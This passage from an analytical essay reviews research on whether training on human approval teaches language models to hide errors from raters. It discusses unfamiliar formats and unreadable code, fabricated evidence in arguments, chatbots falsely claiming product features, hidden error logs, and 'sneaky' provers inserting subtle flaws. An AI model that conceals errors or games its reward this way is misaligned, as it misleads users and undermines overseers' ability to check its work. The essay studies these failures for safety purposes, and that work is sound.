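Even so, right answers in the familiar format earn the highest reward. Within each format, right answers earn more than wrong ones, by 0.6 in the familiar format and 0.3 in the unfamiliar one. Statisticians call this difference Youden's index. In the model that Rad and colleagues analyse, training eventually eliminates wrong answers if the index is positive, and a lower positive value only slows this down. If that held here, a model that kept improving would pass the two-thirds threshold, and the incentive would then favour the familiar format. The unfamiliar format would keep its advantage only on tasks that the model couldn't learn to solve.

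However, Rad and colleagues assume that all wrong answers to a question are equally likely to be accepted, which excludes the possibility that a model could raise this likelihood by changing format. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of errors in automated rewards and report that no comparable theory exists for errors that a model can learn to exploit.

### How far a small advantage can spread

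At p = 0.4 the unfamiliar format has an advantage of 0.08. How much this increases the format's use depends on the KL penalty, which developers commonly add to RLHF to discourage the model from moving away from its starting point. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without this penalty, the best policy is to give only the answer or answers with the highest reward. Even a tiny advantage would then be decisive if training ran to its end point.

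With the penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(reward/β)

where a larger β means a stronger penalty. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same formula for rewards based on human preferences and for rewards based on correctness.

If training can change the model's format but not its accuracy, the formula also applies to formats, with each format's expected reward in place of the reward for a single answer. Suppose the model starts by using the unfamiliar format 1% of the time. At β = 0.05, the advantage of 0.08 multiplies the odds of using that format by exp(1.6), or about 5, which raises its share to about 4.8%. At β = 0.01, it multiplies the odds by exp(8), or about 3,000, and the share rises to about 97%. The unfamiliar format is more common than the familiar one when β is below about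 0.017. These values of β assume rewards between 0 and 1, so we can't compare them directly with values from training runs that use another scale.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that accuracy is fixed. If training could raise accuracy as easily as it changes the format, the model would shift towards right answers in the familiar format, because they receive the highest reward. At β = 0.05, the unfamiliar format's share would then fall from 1% to about 0.14%, and nearly every answer would be right. Real training is presumably somewhere between these two cases. On problems beyond the model's ability, a new notation is probably much easier to learn than a correct solution, so the fixed-accuracy calculation seems more realistic for those problems.

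### What could block the incentive

The model may never try the format. Reinforcement learning works on answers that the model produces, and Rad and colleagues note that it can't create a kind of answer that starts with zero probability. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified model with a single prompt that mistaken rewards for sufficiently rare answers barely affect training over a limited period. This holds even if each update accounts for every possible answer rather than a sample. For longer training, the answers have to be rarer.

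A format that starts at one answer in a million would reach only 0.3% in the example above, even at β = 0.01. It would probably never appear in a run like those in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), which sampled 256 answers at each of up to 500 steps, or up to 128,000 in total. But a model could develop such a format gradually. It could begin by abbreviating one calculation, as the prefix answer to the average-speed problem did with `M`, and add more notation if that raised its reward. No experiment here tested whether each small step would raise the reward enough to lead to the next.

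Egashira and colleagues trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker that was accurate except that it also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to begin with it and mostly continued to reason correctly, but their accuracy levelled off below normal. When the word was "python", they learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

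The researchers then repeated the experiment with many short sequences of tokens (words or parts of words). Sequences that were common at the start tended to spread even if they went with wrong answers, while rare sequences that went with wrong answers became rarer. An unfamiliar format that is both rare and inaccurate might therefore disappear before raters' mistakes could help it spread. Raters' mistakes should also have less effect than in this experiment, where the chosen word guaranteed approval.

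Training doesn't always increase the share of false approvals, either. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined ordinary code tests too weak to catch some bugs. The share did not rise in any of the three model families studied, and in one it drifted down. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the wider literature that the rate of errors matters less than whether the model can find and repeat them. A model might repeat a distinctive notation more easily than a bug that happens to slip past one weak test.

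Raters could also reject what they can't follow. If they rejected about 13% of answers in the unfamiliar format without reading them, the format's advantage at p = 0.4 would disappear, but they would approve only about 70% of correct answers in that format. Egashira and colleagues found that models abandon a format that lowers their reward. When a checker rejected correct answers containing a common piece of mathematical formatting, the models stopped using it and eventually became about as accurate as usual.

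*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) works out how suspicious raters have to be to discourage hidden errors in a similar case. An AI system installs software and can hide error messages from the log that the rater sees. When the log doesn't mention a component, the rater has to guess whether the system never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely, RLHF teaches the system to hide errors. Above a certain level of suspicion, it no longer does. In simulations with an artificial rater, the switch came exactly where the theory predicted.

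Raters' suspicion can also make outputs worse. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message, and a rater who distrusts silence teaches the system to produce long logs that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if RLHF favours a suboptimal policy over an optimal one, the favoured policy must make raters overestimate it more, sacrifice some true performance so that they underestimate it less, or both. Their rater lacks information, whereas someone reading an unfamiliar format has all of it, so the two cases are similar only if the reader doesn't have time to use it.

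People may not be suspicious enough of complexity in practice. For *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2022) ran a laboratory experiment in which senders had to report private information truthfully but could choose how complex to make the report. Senders chose complex reports more than half the time, and this benefited them because receivers made systematic mistakes in assessing those reports. The researchers suggest that receivers were naive about why a report was complex, or overconfident about their ability to understand it. The reports contained no errors, so the experiment shows how readers respond to needless complexity but is only indirect evidence about missed errors.

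A reward model might score unusual text so erratically that raters' mistakes don't carry over to it. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) examined a benchmark in which right answers to maths problems always gave the result in a LaTeX box and wrong ones always gave it under a heading. When they swapped the two formats, a reward model's accuracy at ranking right answers above wrong ones could fall from over 95% to 73%. A reward model this sensitive to format could easily give an unfamiliar notation a low score and so discourage it.

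A language model can still learn from scores that developers can't predict, because a reward model normally gives the same text the same score each time. If the reward model happens to overrate an unusual format, the language model can learn to use it, even if people would reject that format at once. Erratic scoring therefore weakens the link between raters' mistakes and training, but it doesn't generally stop unusual formats from getting high scores.

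Raters could also learn the format. If practice cut the share of errors they missed from 50% to below about 37%, the unfamiliar format would lose its advantage at p = 0.4, even if they approved correct answers no more often than before. This would affect training only if developers collected new ratings and updated the reward model, since a fixed reward model would still reflect the raters' earlier mistakes. Training might also shift the model to another format. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes models and evaluators as adapting to each other during training, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that after developers repair an evaluator, further training responds to the repair.

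### Selection, drift and concealment

If a trained model often put wrong answers in a strange notation, at least three explanations would be possible. Training might have selected the notation because raters missed errors in it. The model might have drifted into it because nothing rewarded clarity. Or the model might be using it deliberately to conceal errors.

Selection doesn't require the model to understand raters, and drift doesn't depend on missed errors. Wang and Huang prove in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) that, under a set of assumptions, a model with limited resources will put too little effort into qualities that its evaluation doesn't measure. So a model's writing should be less clear if nobody scores clarity. But this doesn't explain why a model would adopt a strange notation, because familiar formats are probably easiest to produce for a model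 trained mostly on human writing.

The formula for the KL penalty also gives no reason to expect drift. Two formats with equal rewards keep their starting shares, so a notation used in 1% of outputs would stay at 1%. For its share to drift upwards, something else would have to favour the notation, such as a reward for brevity or an improvement in the model's own accuracy. If drift raised the share from 1% to 5%, and developers then began a new round of training from that model, selection at β = 0.05 would take the share to about 21%, compared with 4.8% when starting from 1%.

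Deliberate concealment would also require the model to represent its answer as probably wrong and the format as likely to keep the rater from noticing. The word "deceptive" doesn't always imply this. Lang and colleagues use "deceptive inflation" for any policy that scores better with raters while making them overestimate it more, whether or not the model intends to mislead them.

A developer could separate selection from drift by training the same starting model twice, once on ratings and once on true correctness. Drift should appear in both runs, but selection for missed errors should appear only in the first. A third run could use raters who had practised checking the notation. If the format spread less in that run, and those raters approved correct answers at least as often, that would be more direct evidence that missed errors were the cause.

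Wen and colleagues made the first of these comparisons for misleading answers in general. The missed-error rate rose much less when they trained on true correctness than when they trained on their imitation of human judgement. In the question-answering task, training on true correctness also tended to produce unconvincing explanations that left raters unsure. This favours selection over drift as the main explanation of their results, but they didn't isolate the effect of format.

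A developer can test for concealment after training by changing only what the model is told about its rater. If told that the rater reads prefix notation fluently, a model that uses the notation to communicate clearly might use it more. A model that uses it to hide errors should use it less for answers it judges to be wrong. If the format is a habit, the information should make little difference. The test would need descriptions of raters that didn't appear in training, because selection could also teach a model to vary its format in response to a cue it had often seen.

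The model's written reasoning may provide further evidence. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) scores reasoning on coding tasks from 0 to 5 for whether the model assesses its own correctness, whether it predicts what the evaluator will accept, and whether it identifies a way to exploit the difference between the two. High scores on all three just before a change of notation would be strong evidence of concealment, but low scores would be much weaker evidence against it, because a model may not write down everything that influences its answer.

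## Experiments on training for human approval

The most direct test of whether training for approval makes errors harder to catch is to have people judge a model's answers before and after the training. Wen and colleagues did this with a reading task and a programming task, and presented the results at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. Nobody is known to have repeated the human part of their experiment, but a later critique found serious problems with how they trained the models.

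### The reading and programming tasks

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues cut the four answer choices to two, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose one and argue for it. The programming problems came from APPS, which has an average of 34 tests per problem. A Python program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

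Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. They first learned to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning then raised one of three training rewards:

- For reading, a **task-specific reward model** imitated people's verdicts on arguments about such questions.
- Also for reading, a **general reward model** learned from 38,716 pairs of answers that users had voted on in Chatbot Arena.
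- For programming, there was no reward model. A program earned the reward if it passed the **two simplest tests** for the problem.

The programming reward was meant to imitate human raters. In a pilot study, raters often relied on tests they wrote themselves, with an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between raters.

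In the main study, 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each reading answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run the code on inputs of their choice. Some recruits had already been screened out, including people who blindly agreed with the model. Wen and colleagues used 250 questions per dataset, paid raters more for correct verdicts, and didn't tell them whether an output came from before or after the reinforcement learning.

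### How many errors the raters missed

Raters approved more outputs after training, although the models were hardly more accurate.

| Task and reward | Missed-error rate, before | Missed-error rate, after | All wrong verdicts, before | All wrong verdicts, after | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% | +9.4 points |
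| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% | +14.3 points |

After training with the task-specific reward model, raters did worse than if they had tossed a coin.

The table also suggests that raters mostly became less discerning, rather than more lenient. If we assume that accuracy didn't change, we can work out where the extra approvals came from. In programming, wrong programs that raters accepted grew by about 14 percentage points as a share of all outputs, while right programs that they accepted didn't grow. With the general reward model, accepted wrong outputs grew by about 8 points and accepted right ones by about 1 point. With the task-specific reward model, accepted wrong outputs grew by about 11 points and accepted right ones shrank by about 5.

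The missed-error rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, which makes the comparison fairer but leaves about 100 questions per dataset. If each output received one verdict, the 95% margin of error on each increase is roughly 13 points. The increases are therefore probably real, but their size is uncertain. The error rate rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming. With only ten raters, the programming result was barely significant (p = 0.049).

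Raters missed more errors in the trained model's output, but not because they put in less effort. When checking reading-comprehension answers, they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, which were also more varied.

In the reading task, the trained model's errors were hidden in ordinary prose. The starting model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, or gave irrelevant evidence. The trained model argued more consistently and fabricated more convincing evidence. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with what looked like a long quotation full of economic statistics. The rater accepted the answer and cited the statistics as a reason.

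Missed errors increased more in reading than in programming, so a model's errors can become harder to find without an unfamiliar format.

### Programs that were harder to read

The programming task offers better evidence about format, because the trained model's wrong programs were less readable. Wen and colleagues found that, after training, wrong programs had fewer helper functions (named blocks of code that each do one part of the job) and higher cyclomatic complexity (roughly the number of places where a program can branch, plus one).

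Two incorrect programs for the same problem show how this could matter. The starting model's program reads a list of numbers and a series of queries, sorts the list, and passes each query to a short helper function, `check`, which compares two numbers from the list and returns 1 or 0. Because the decision is all in one place, raters could easily find the error.

The trained model's program has no helper functions and puts everything into nested loops and if-statements. Raters put more effort into writing tests, but the program passed all of them and misled the raters. It passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests for the problem, compared with 58.3% for the more readable program.

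In another pair, raters saw just by reading the starting model's program that it had left out a condition. They struggled to follow the trained model's program, which passed all three tests they wrote. On the APPS tests, the trained model's program again did worse, passing 32.6% compared with 58.1% for the starting model's readable program.

The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that raters look for first. In one problem, the program must work out whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. The starting model's program reads the two previous banknotes without checking that they exist, and raters quickly noticed. (Wen and colleagues say this would crash the program. In Python, it would usually read notes from the end of the queue instead, which is also a bug.) The trained model's program checks that an earlier note exists before reading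 it. The program was still wrong, but it passed all five tests that raters wrote. The extra check changed the code's behaviour and probably also made the program look more careful.

It is hard to say how many of the additional missed errors were due to poor readability. Wen and colleagues think that unreadable code forced raters to rely on tests, which the trained model was good at passing. But raters in the pilot study had often relied on tests too, and those in the main study wrote only slightly more tests for the trained model's code. A model rewarded for passing simple tests would probably pass many of the raters' simple tests no matter how its code was laid out.

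The reward also couldn't have favoured unreadable code for confusing people, because it came from running two tests, and no person or reward model read the code during training. The change in style must have had another cause. For example, a program may need extra branches to handle a few simple inputs correctly without solving the general problem. The experiment therefore shows that training on an imperfect reward can produce code that people find hard to check, but it doesn't show that raters' mistakes selected for such code.

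To measure the effect of readability, researchers could put the same bugs into code with clear helper functions, but Wen and colleagues didn't do this.

They tested whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its output, could find the errors that people missed. Their probe was based on one that had distinguished good from bad programs almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. On the model trained with the two simplest tests, it did little better than guessing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a preregistered study of invented references, interprets this as the probe failing to transfer from one kind of error to another. The model's internal activity might still contain signs that a program is wrong.

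### Stories cut short

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue that much of the effect may come from flaws in the training setup. They had planned to build on the experiment, and at first they reproduced its training result for reading with the general reward model, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained model chose the same letter for about 98% of its answers, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model already chose B 88.5% of the time.

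The cause was in the code, which cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, although the model could have taken in 4,096. Chandna and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o, to check whether each shortened story still contained enough information to answer the question, and found that about 86–88% did not.

The reward models were given only the question, the two possible answers and the argument they were scoring. Without the story, they couldn't distinguish real quotations from invented ones, and they usually couldn't check the answer. The model couldn't determine the answer to most questions either, so it could raise its reward by sounding convincing but not by becoming more accurate.

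For their corrected run, Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story. This required Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read much longer texts. They also had the model give its reasons before its answer, and changed the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during reinforcement learning, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. (An appendix describes a rise from 36% to 70%.)

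Another run kept the new model and instructions but cut the stories again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story caused most of the improvement.

This second run doesn't rule out the effect that Wen and colleagues described, even under the new setup. Chandna and colleagues say the run shows that reward hacking had already disappeared, since accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. But the original claim doesn't require accuracy to fall. A model that keeps guessing while its arguments earn higher scores could still become better at misleading people.

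Chandna and colleagues also criticize the setup of the programming task, which cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. They suggest that the limit may have encouraged denser code, which would be harder for people to read. If so, the dense style might have been a way to save space, unrelated to human approval.

The limit explains the missing helper functions better than the extra branches and checks, because leaving out a helper function saves a few tokens, while branches and checks use more. The shortened descriptions could still account for some of the complexity, since a model that can't see the whole problem might add branches to cover cases it has to guess at. If the trained model's correct programs also became harder to read, a general pressure on style would be a likelier cause than anything specific to errors. Chandna and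 colleagues didn't rerun the programming experiment, so their explanation is untested.

The rerun covered only one of the three combinations of task and reward and used no human raters. It shows that a model given enough information can learn to answer correctly, but not whether people would find the remaining errors easier or harder to catch.

Raters could miss a larger share of errors while accepting fewer wrong answers overall. If the missed-error rate in the corrected run rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original experiment, wrong answers that raters accepted would still fall from about 24% of all answers to about 20%, because the model would make fewer errors. A developer might be satisfied with that, but anyone checking an individual wrong answer would be more likely to miss the error.

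Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has happened in products trained on user feedback. But they argue that we can learn little from the experiment about how strong the incentive is in ordinary RLHF.

### The original authors' reply

The original authors replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They wanted to see whether flawed supervision would lead a model to mislead people, and they hadn't prompted, trained or explicitly rewarded it to do so. They regard intentionality as a matter of degree and still describe the misleading behaviour as unintended.

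They said that leaving out the story simulated raters who don't have time to check a long article. The first author also told Chandna and colleagues that human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. The reward model was also a poor imitation of even a hurried rater, because it couldn't check any quotations, while the raters in the main study had the passage for three minutes and could check at least some.

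The authors replied to criticism of the shortened inputs that popular training software often truncates text and that many companies can't afford to train on long documents. That may be true, but a competent developer would probably notice that most of the questions had become unanswerable. The paper also didn't mention these features of the setup and described its methods as "standard, innocuous practices".

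The reply is more persuasive about intent than about realism. The models learned to mislead raters without being instructed to, and the human results can't be dismissed as a software error, since the raters accepted more wrong answers. But in the reading experiment, neither the model nor the reward model had the necessary information, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to training in which both have it.

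### Later experiments

Other researchers have since trained models on preferences or satisfaction, but they have mostly measured things other than the errors people miss. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that people consistently preferred models trained on human preferences. The trained models' first replies averaged 355 characters, up from 306 for the original model. Training also amplified traits that people rewarded, especially flattery and attempts to build a relationship with the user. These results confirm that training can shift a model's style toward people's tastes, but they don't show whether the new style hid errors.

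*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a more troubling change in language after RLHF. In marketplace tests, more than 80% of a model's answers received the highest satisfaction rating after the training, an increase of 48%. The model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). On a separate set of political questions, weasel words increased by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. These changes in wording and framing could make an answer harder to check, but they are all familiar to readers.

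An experiment in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is more directly relevant to the dispute over the missing stories. The researchers trained chatbots to advise customers, and another language model played the customers during training. In the shopping version, the chatbot could always see a table of the products' features, while the customer had to rely on its advice. The customer rated the service before finding out whether the purchase was suitable.

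During training, satisfaction rose while the customer's real benefit fell. Liang and colleagues scored the benefit as −1 if the customer bought a product without a required feature, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and up to 1, depending on the price, if the customer bought a suitable product. The average eventually fell below zero, so customers would on average have done better to buy nothing. In one example, a customer wanted a screen with 8K resolution, and the trained chatbot claimed that two of the products had it when neither did.

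Unlike the model with the shortened stories, this chatbot had access to the facts and still learned to give false information. The person or model giving the reward also needs enough information to recognise a wrong answer.

| Experiment | Did the model have the facts? | Did the source of the reward have them? | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, reading | Rarely | No | Accuracy about the same, more errors missed |
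| Liang and colleagues, shopping | Yes | No | Satisfaction up, real benefit down |
| Chandna and colleagues, corrected reading task | Yes | Yes | Accuracy up, missed errors not measured |

When Liang and colleagues showed the simulated customer the likely outcome before asking for a rating, training raised both satisfaction and real benefit. In a test with human participants, people were also more satisfied and made better choices with the chatbot trained this way. The study measured how the purchases turned out and how often people regretted them, not whether people could spot a false claim in the advice.

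As with the hidden error messages that Lang and colleagues analysed, a rater who sees an unfamiliar format is in the customer's position only if they don't have time to work through it. If raters have enough time, training might go as well as it did in the corrected reading task.

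## Training for correct answers and training for checkable ones

In the corrected reading task, training raised the model's accuracy, but nobody measured whether people could still find the remaining errors. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, did measure how accurately people judged a model's solutions to school arithmetic problems. They found that a model rewarded only for right answers learned to write solutions that people judged less accurately. They then tried to train a model to write solutions that were both correct and easy to check.

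### Rewarding only the final answer

The task was to solve grade-school word problems with known numerical answers. The model, from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, already had some training on mathematical writing, including proofs written by people. During reinforcement learning, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one and rewarded a match. Apart from a small KL penalty, nothing else about the solution affected the reward.

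The model became good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer because it started solving each question in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, although they still ended in the right answer. After about 8,000 training steps, accuracy fell sharply because the solutions had reached the maximum length.

Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 people to judge solutions from before this training, after 3,000 steps and after 7,000 steps. People had 45 seconds for each solution and couldn't use a calculator or scratch paper. They saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions from each stage, and nobody told them whether their verdicts were correct. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements in the main study.

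Before the training, people could reliably tell the model's right solutions from its wrong ones. Afterward, they were slower and less accurate. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the same research, reports that they made nearly twice as many mistakes. Accuracy fell most on questions that the model couldn't reliably solve, which is where people most need to spot errors.

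However, these mistakes include rejecting right solutions as well as accepting wrong ones, and the published averages don't separate the two. In the earlier invented example, the unfamiliar format lowered sensitivity, which raised wrong verdicts on an even mix of right and wrong answers from 20% to 35%. A rater whose sensitivity hadn't changed would also be wrong 35% of the time if they became so suspicious that they caught 99% of wrong answers but rejected 69% of right ones. People might well react this way to text they can't understand. The experiment therefore shows that people judged the solutions less accurately, but it doesn't show that they missed more errors.

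The scoring may also exaggerate the effect. People were told to judge the whole solution, but the program labeled solutions right or wrong by comparing only the final answers. Someone who rejected a garbled argument that ended in the right number was presumably marked wrong.

No person or reward model scored the solutions during training, so misleading a rater couldn't have increased the model's reward. Of the three causes discussed earlier, that leaves drift. Solving a question in several ways may have helped the model get the right answer, and the reward didn't depend on whether the result was readable. It's harder to see how the unintelligible text that came later would have helped. A developer whose model's answers have become hard to check therefore can't conclude from this alone that raters' mistakes were the cause.

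Length could also explain much of the difficulty. Someone with 45 seconds may not reach the end of a solution that works through the problem three times, even if every line is in plain English. Kirchner and colleagues didn't separate the effects of length and strange wording.

### The prover-verifier game

To keep solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues adapted a game that Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, estimates whether each one is correct. The aim is for the pair to have two properties:

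- **Completeness:** for every problem, a helpful prover writes a correct solution and the verifier accepts it.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even one from a prover trained to fool it.

Soundness has to hold only against provers from the same model family as the helpful one, because those are the models whose answers the verifier will have to check. No real verifier is perfect, so the researchers looked for approximate versions of both properties. Approximate completeness means that the prover is usually right and the verifier usually approves correct answers. Approximate soundness means that the verifier rarely misses errors in solutions written to deceive it.

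Soundness is harder to achieve than a low missed-error rate on ordinary mistakes. The checker in Egashira and colleagues' experiment, for example, could have had a very low rate until the model discovered the word that guaranteed approval.

Kirchner and colleagues proved that if provers can use any strategy, the two properties hold exactly when the game has an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to its strategy first and the provers respond as well as they can. The main idea is that if the verifier accepted even one wrong solution, a prover trying to fool it would gain by writing that solution, so the verifier would do better to reject it. Real models can't use every strategy, and training may never reach an equilibrium, so the proof gives a reason to try the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

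### Rounds, roles and rewards

Each round begins by training the verifier to score right solutions higher than wrong ones to the same problem. This is much like training a reward model on raters' choices, except that the known answer, rather than a rater, determines which solution should score higher.

The researchers then keep the verifier fixed and train the prover by reinforcement learning. The same prover model plays two roles. Half the time it is "helpful" and must explain a correct solution. The other half it is "sneaky" and is told to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, without pointing the flaw out.

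The prover's reward depends on its role, whether its answer is correct, and the verifier's score for its solution minus the average score for its solutions to that problem in that role. This difference is s in the table.

| Role and verifier's score | Reward if the answer is correct | Reward if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful, above average | +s | −s |
| Sneaky, above average | −s | +s |
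| Either role, average or below | −1 | −1 |

This reward puts more weight on convincing the verifier than one might expect. In the helpful role, a correct solution that scores half a point below average receives −1, while a wrong solution that scores half a point above average receives only −0.5. The researchers chose this rule because training worked better with it in practice.

After each round, the wrong solutions that the verifier accepted as correct go into its training data. The same trick should fail in the next round, so the prover needs a different one. Both models start each round from their original state, and only the mix of examples used to train the verifier changes. The prover and verifier train on separate halves of the problems.

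### What people could check

No one rated solutions during this training either, but over the rounds it helped people judge the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, people judged them about as accurately as solutions from before the training, although the prover had become much better at solving the problems. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that what helped a small model also helped people.

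One example shows how the solutions changed. In the problem, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3. Before the game, the model gave two short calculations. By the fifth round, it repeated Aliya's age, wrote that it would work out Shawna's age, repeated how the two ages were related, and did the multiplication. It did the same for the father. The longer solution is a little tedious, but readers can check each step without looking back at the question.

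The sneaky solutions changed too. In the first rounds they often contained several obvious mistakes. One early solution to a problem about selling lemonade included several sentences on the meaning of the word "lemonade". By a later round, a sneaky solution looked like ordinary homework. In one problem, Tom and Jerry split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet with paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution gave 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 and rounded up to four gallons, so each of them paid $100. The correct result is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each should pay $75.

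GPT-4's ratings of short passages from the sneaky solutions followed the same pattern. The worst passage in each solution still scored very badly, but the average passage improved over the rounds, so the errors had become more localised.

Under strong pressure to hide errors, the sneaky prover wrote solutions in a familiar format with one false step, rather than in strange notation. Ordinary training might have a different result, because here the instructions asked for a subtle flaw in a coherent solution, and the verifier had already learned to reject the odd solutions from earlier rounds. Still, the result shows that training a model to pass errors off as correct doesn't necessarily make its answers look unusual.

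The evidence that people found these errors harder to spot is weak. They labelled a comparatively high share of sneaky solutions correctly, but the share fell over the rounds. This result comes from a pilot study that the researchers consider potentially flawed. Only ten people took part, and they had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Practice should have made them more accurate in later rounds, so it can't explain the decline, but fatigue could. The result for helpful solutions is much stronger because it comes from the main study, in which the researchers assigned solutions to people at random.

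The verifiers became harder to fool. The researchers used three different rewards to train new provers solely to attack each verifier. These provers generally needed more training to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size, measured by the computation used in its initial training, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers from after the first round. When it was a thousandth of the prover's size, two of the three kinds of attack worked until the last of the five rounds.

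### When the verifier learns the format instead

A verifier can appear to recognise errors when it has only learned to recognise a format. If all helpful solutions share one style and all sneaky ones share another, the verifier can separate right from wrong without checking any arithmetic. The prover is then rewarded for using the helpful style, but not for writing a solution that is easy to check.

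Kirchner and colleagues found signs of this in the early rounds. They trained a very small model to guess which role had produced a solution. It guessed almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but no better than chance in the last round. By then, the verifier no longer had obvious differences in style to rely on.

This depended on the reward. The researchers also tried a rule that gave the prover the verifier's score if its answer suited its role, and a fixed penalty otherwise. Under that rule, the two roles kept distinct styles throughout training, and the sneaky prover did not consistently take longer to fool the verifier in later rounds. The researchers suspect this difference in style prevented the verifier from learning to recognise correct solutions. They did not test those solutions on people, and they say better settings or more rounds might have helped.

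The reward model that Wu and colleagues tested had a similar weakness. A developer who trains a judge to be suspicious of a notation should therefore include correct answers in that notation in the training data. Otherwise the judge may learn to reject any answer that uses it.

The size of the verifier also mattered:

| Verifier's size relative to the prover | Result of the game |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, weak provers and solutions that were hard to read |
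| From 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | The helpful prover improved, and the sneaky one struggled more in later rounds |
| The same size | Strong provers, but solutions that were hard to read, and a verifier that did not become more robust |

With the smallest verifier, the prover learned to fill a solution with phrases about defining "useful notations" and "useful concepts". It then turned the question about Shawna's family into a calculation in dollars and gave the father's age as 385. A verifier this weak seems to have rewarded solutions for looking mathematically careful, much as Eriksson's readers gave credit for a meaningless equation.

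Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier as large as the prover fails because the prover can easily predict the verifier's mistakes, though they can't rule out that poorly chosen settings caused the failure. Another possibility is that a large verifier can follow solutions that most people can't, so training does little to make the prover write clearly. Either way, a developer who replaces raters with the strongest available model judge shouldn't assume that the answers will stay easy for people to check.

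The researchers also tried the game without roles, rewarding the prover only for the verifier's score, which is closer to ordinary RLHF. They continued each round until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct, then added its solutions to the verifier's training data. The verifiers became somewhat harder to fool, but people's accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds. This result also comes from the flawed pilot, so it is only weak evidence that retraining a reward model this way doesn't help readers.

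### The cost in accuracy

According to OpenAI, the helpful prover's accuracy improved about half as much as that of the model trained only for correct answers. Researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

Whether clearer solutions justify lower accuracy depends on how many errors people miss. In a hypothetical example, one model gets 20% of questions wrong and people miss half of its errors. A second model writes clearer solutions but gets 40% wrong, and people miss a quarter of its errors. With either model, people accept wrong answers to 10% of the questions, but the first model gives more right answers. The clearer model leaves fewer undetected errors only if the share of errors people miss falls by a larger factor than the share of wrong answers rises.

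The experiment doesn't provide the missed-error rates needed for this calculation. A user who never checks answers should prefer the more accurate model. Clarity matters more to someone who checks every answer and for whom a single undetected error would have serious consequences.

Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overestimated how much accuracy is lost by training for checkable solutions, because their model had to use the same text both to solve the problem and to explain it. A second model that rewrote the first one's working might avoid some of the loss. They could also have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, while the solutions were still fairly readable, but they knew of no principled way to decide when.

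The game also needs problems with known answers, so that the researchers can tell which solutions are correct, but raters are most useful on questions where nobody knows the answer. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to write clearly on problems with known answers would also write clearly on other problems, but they trained on only one set of school problems and did not test this.

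### The text a model reasons in

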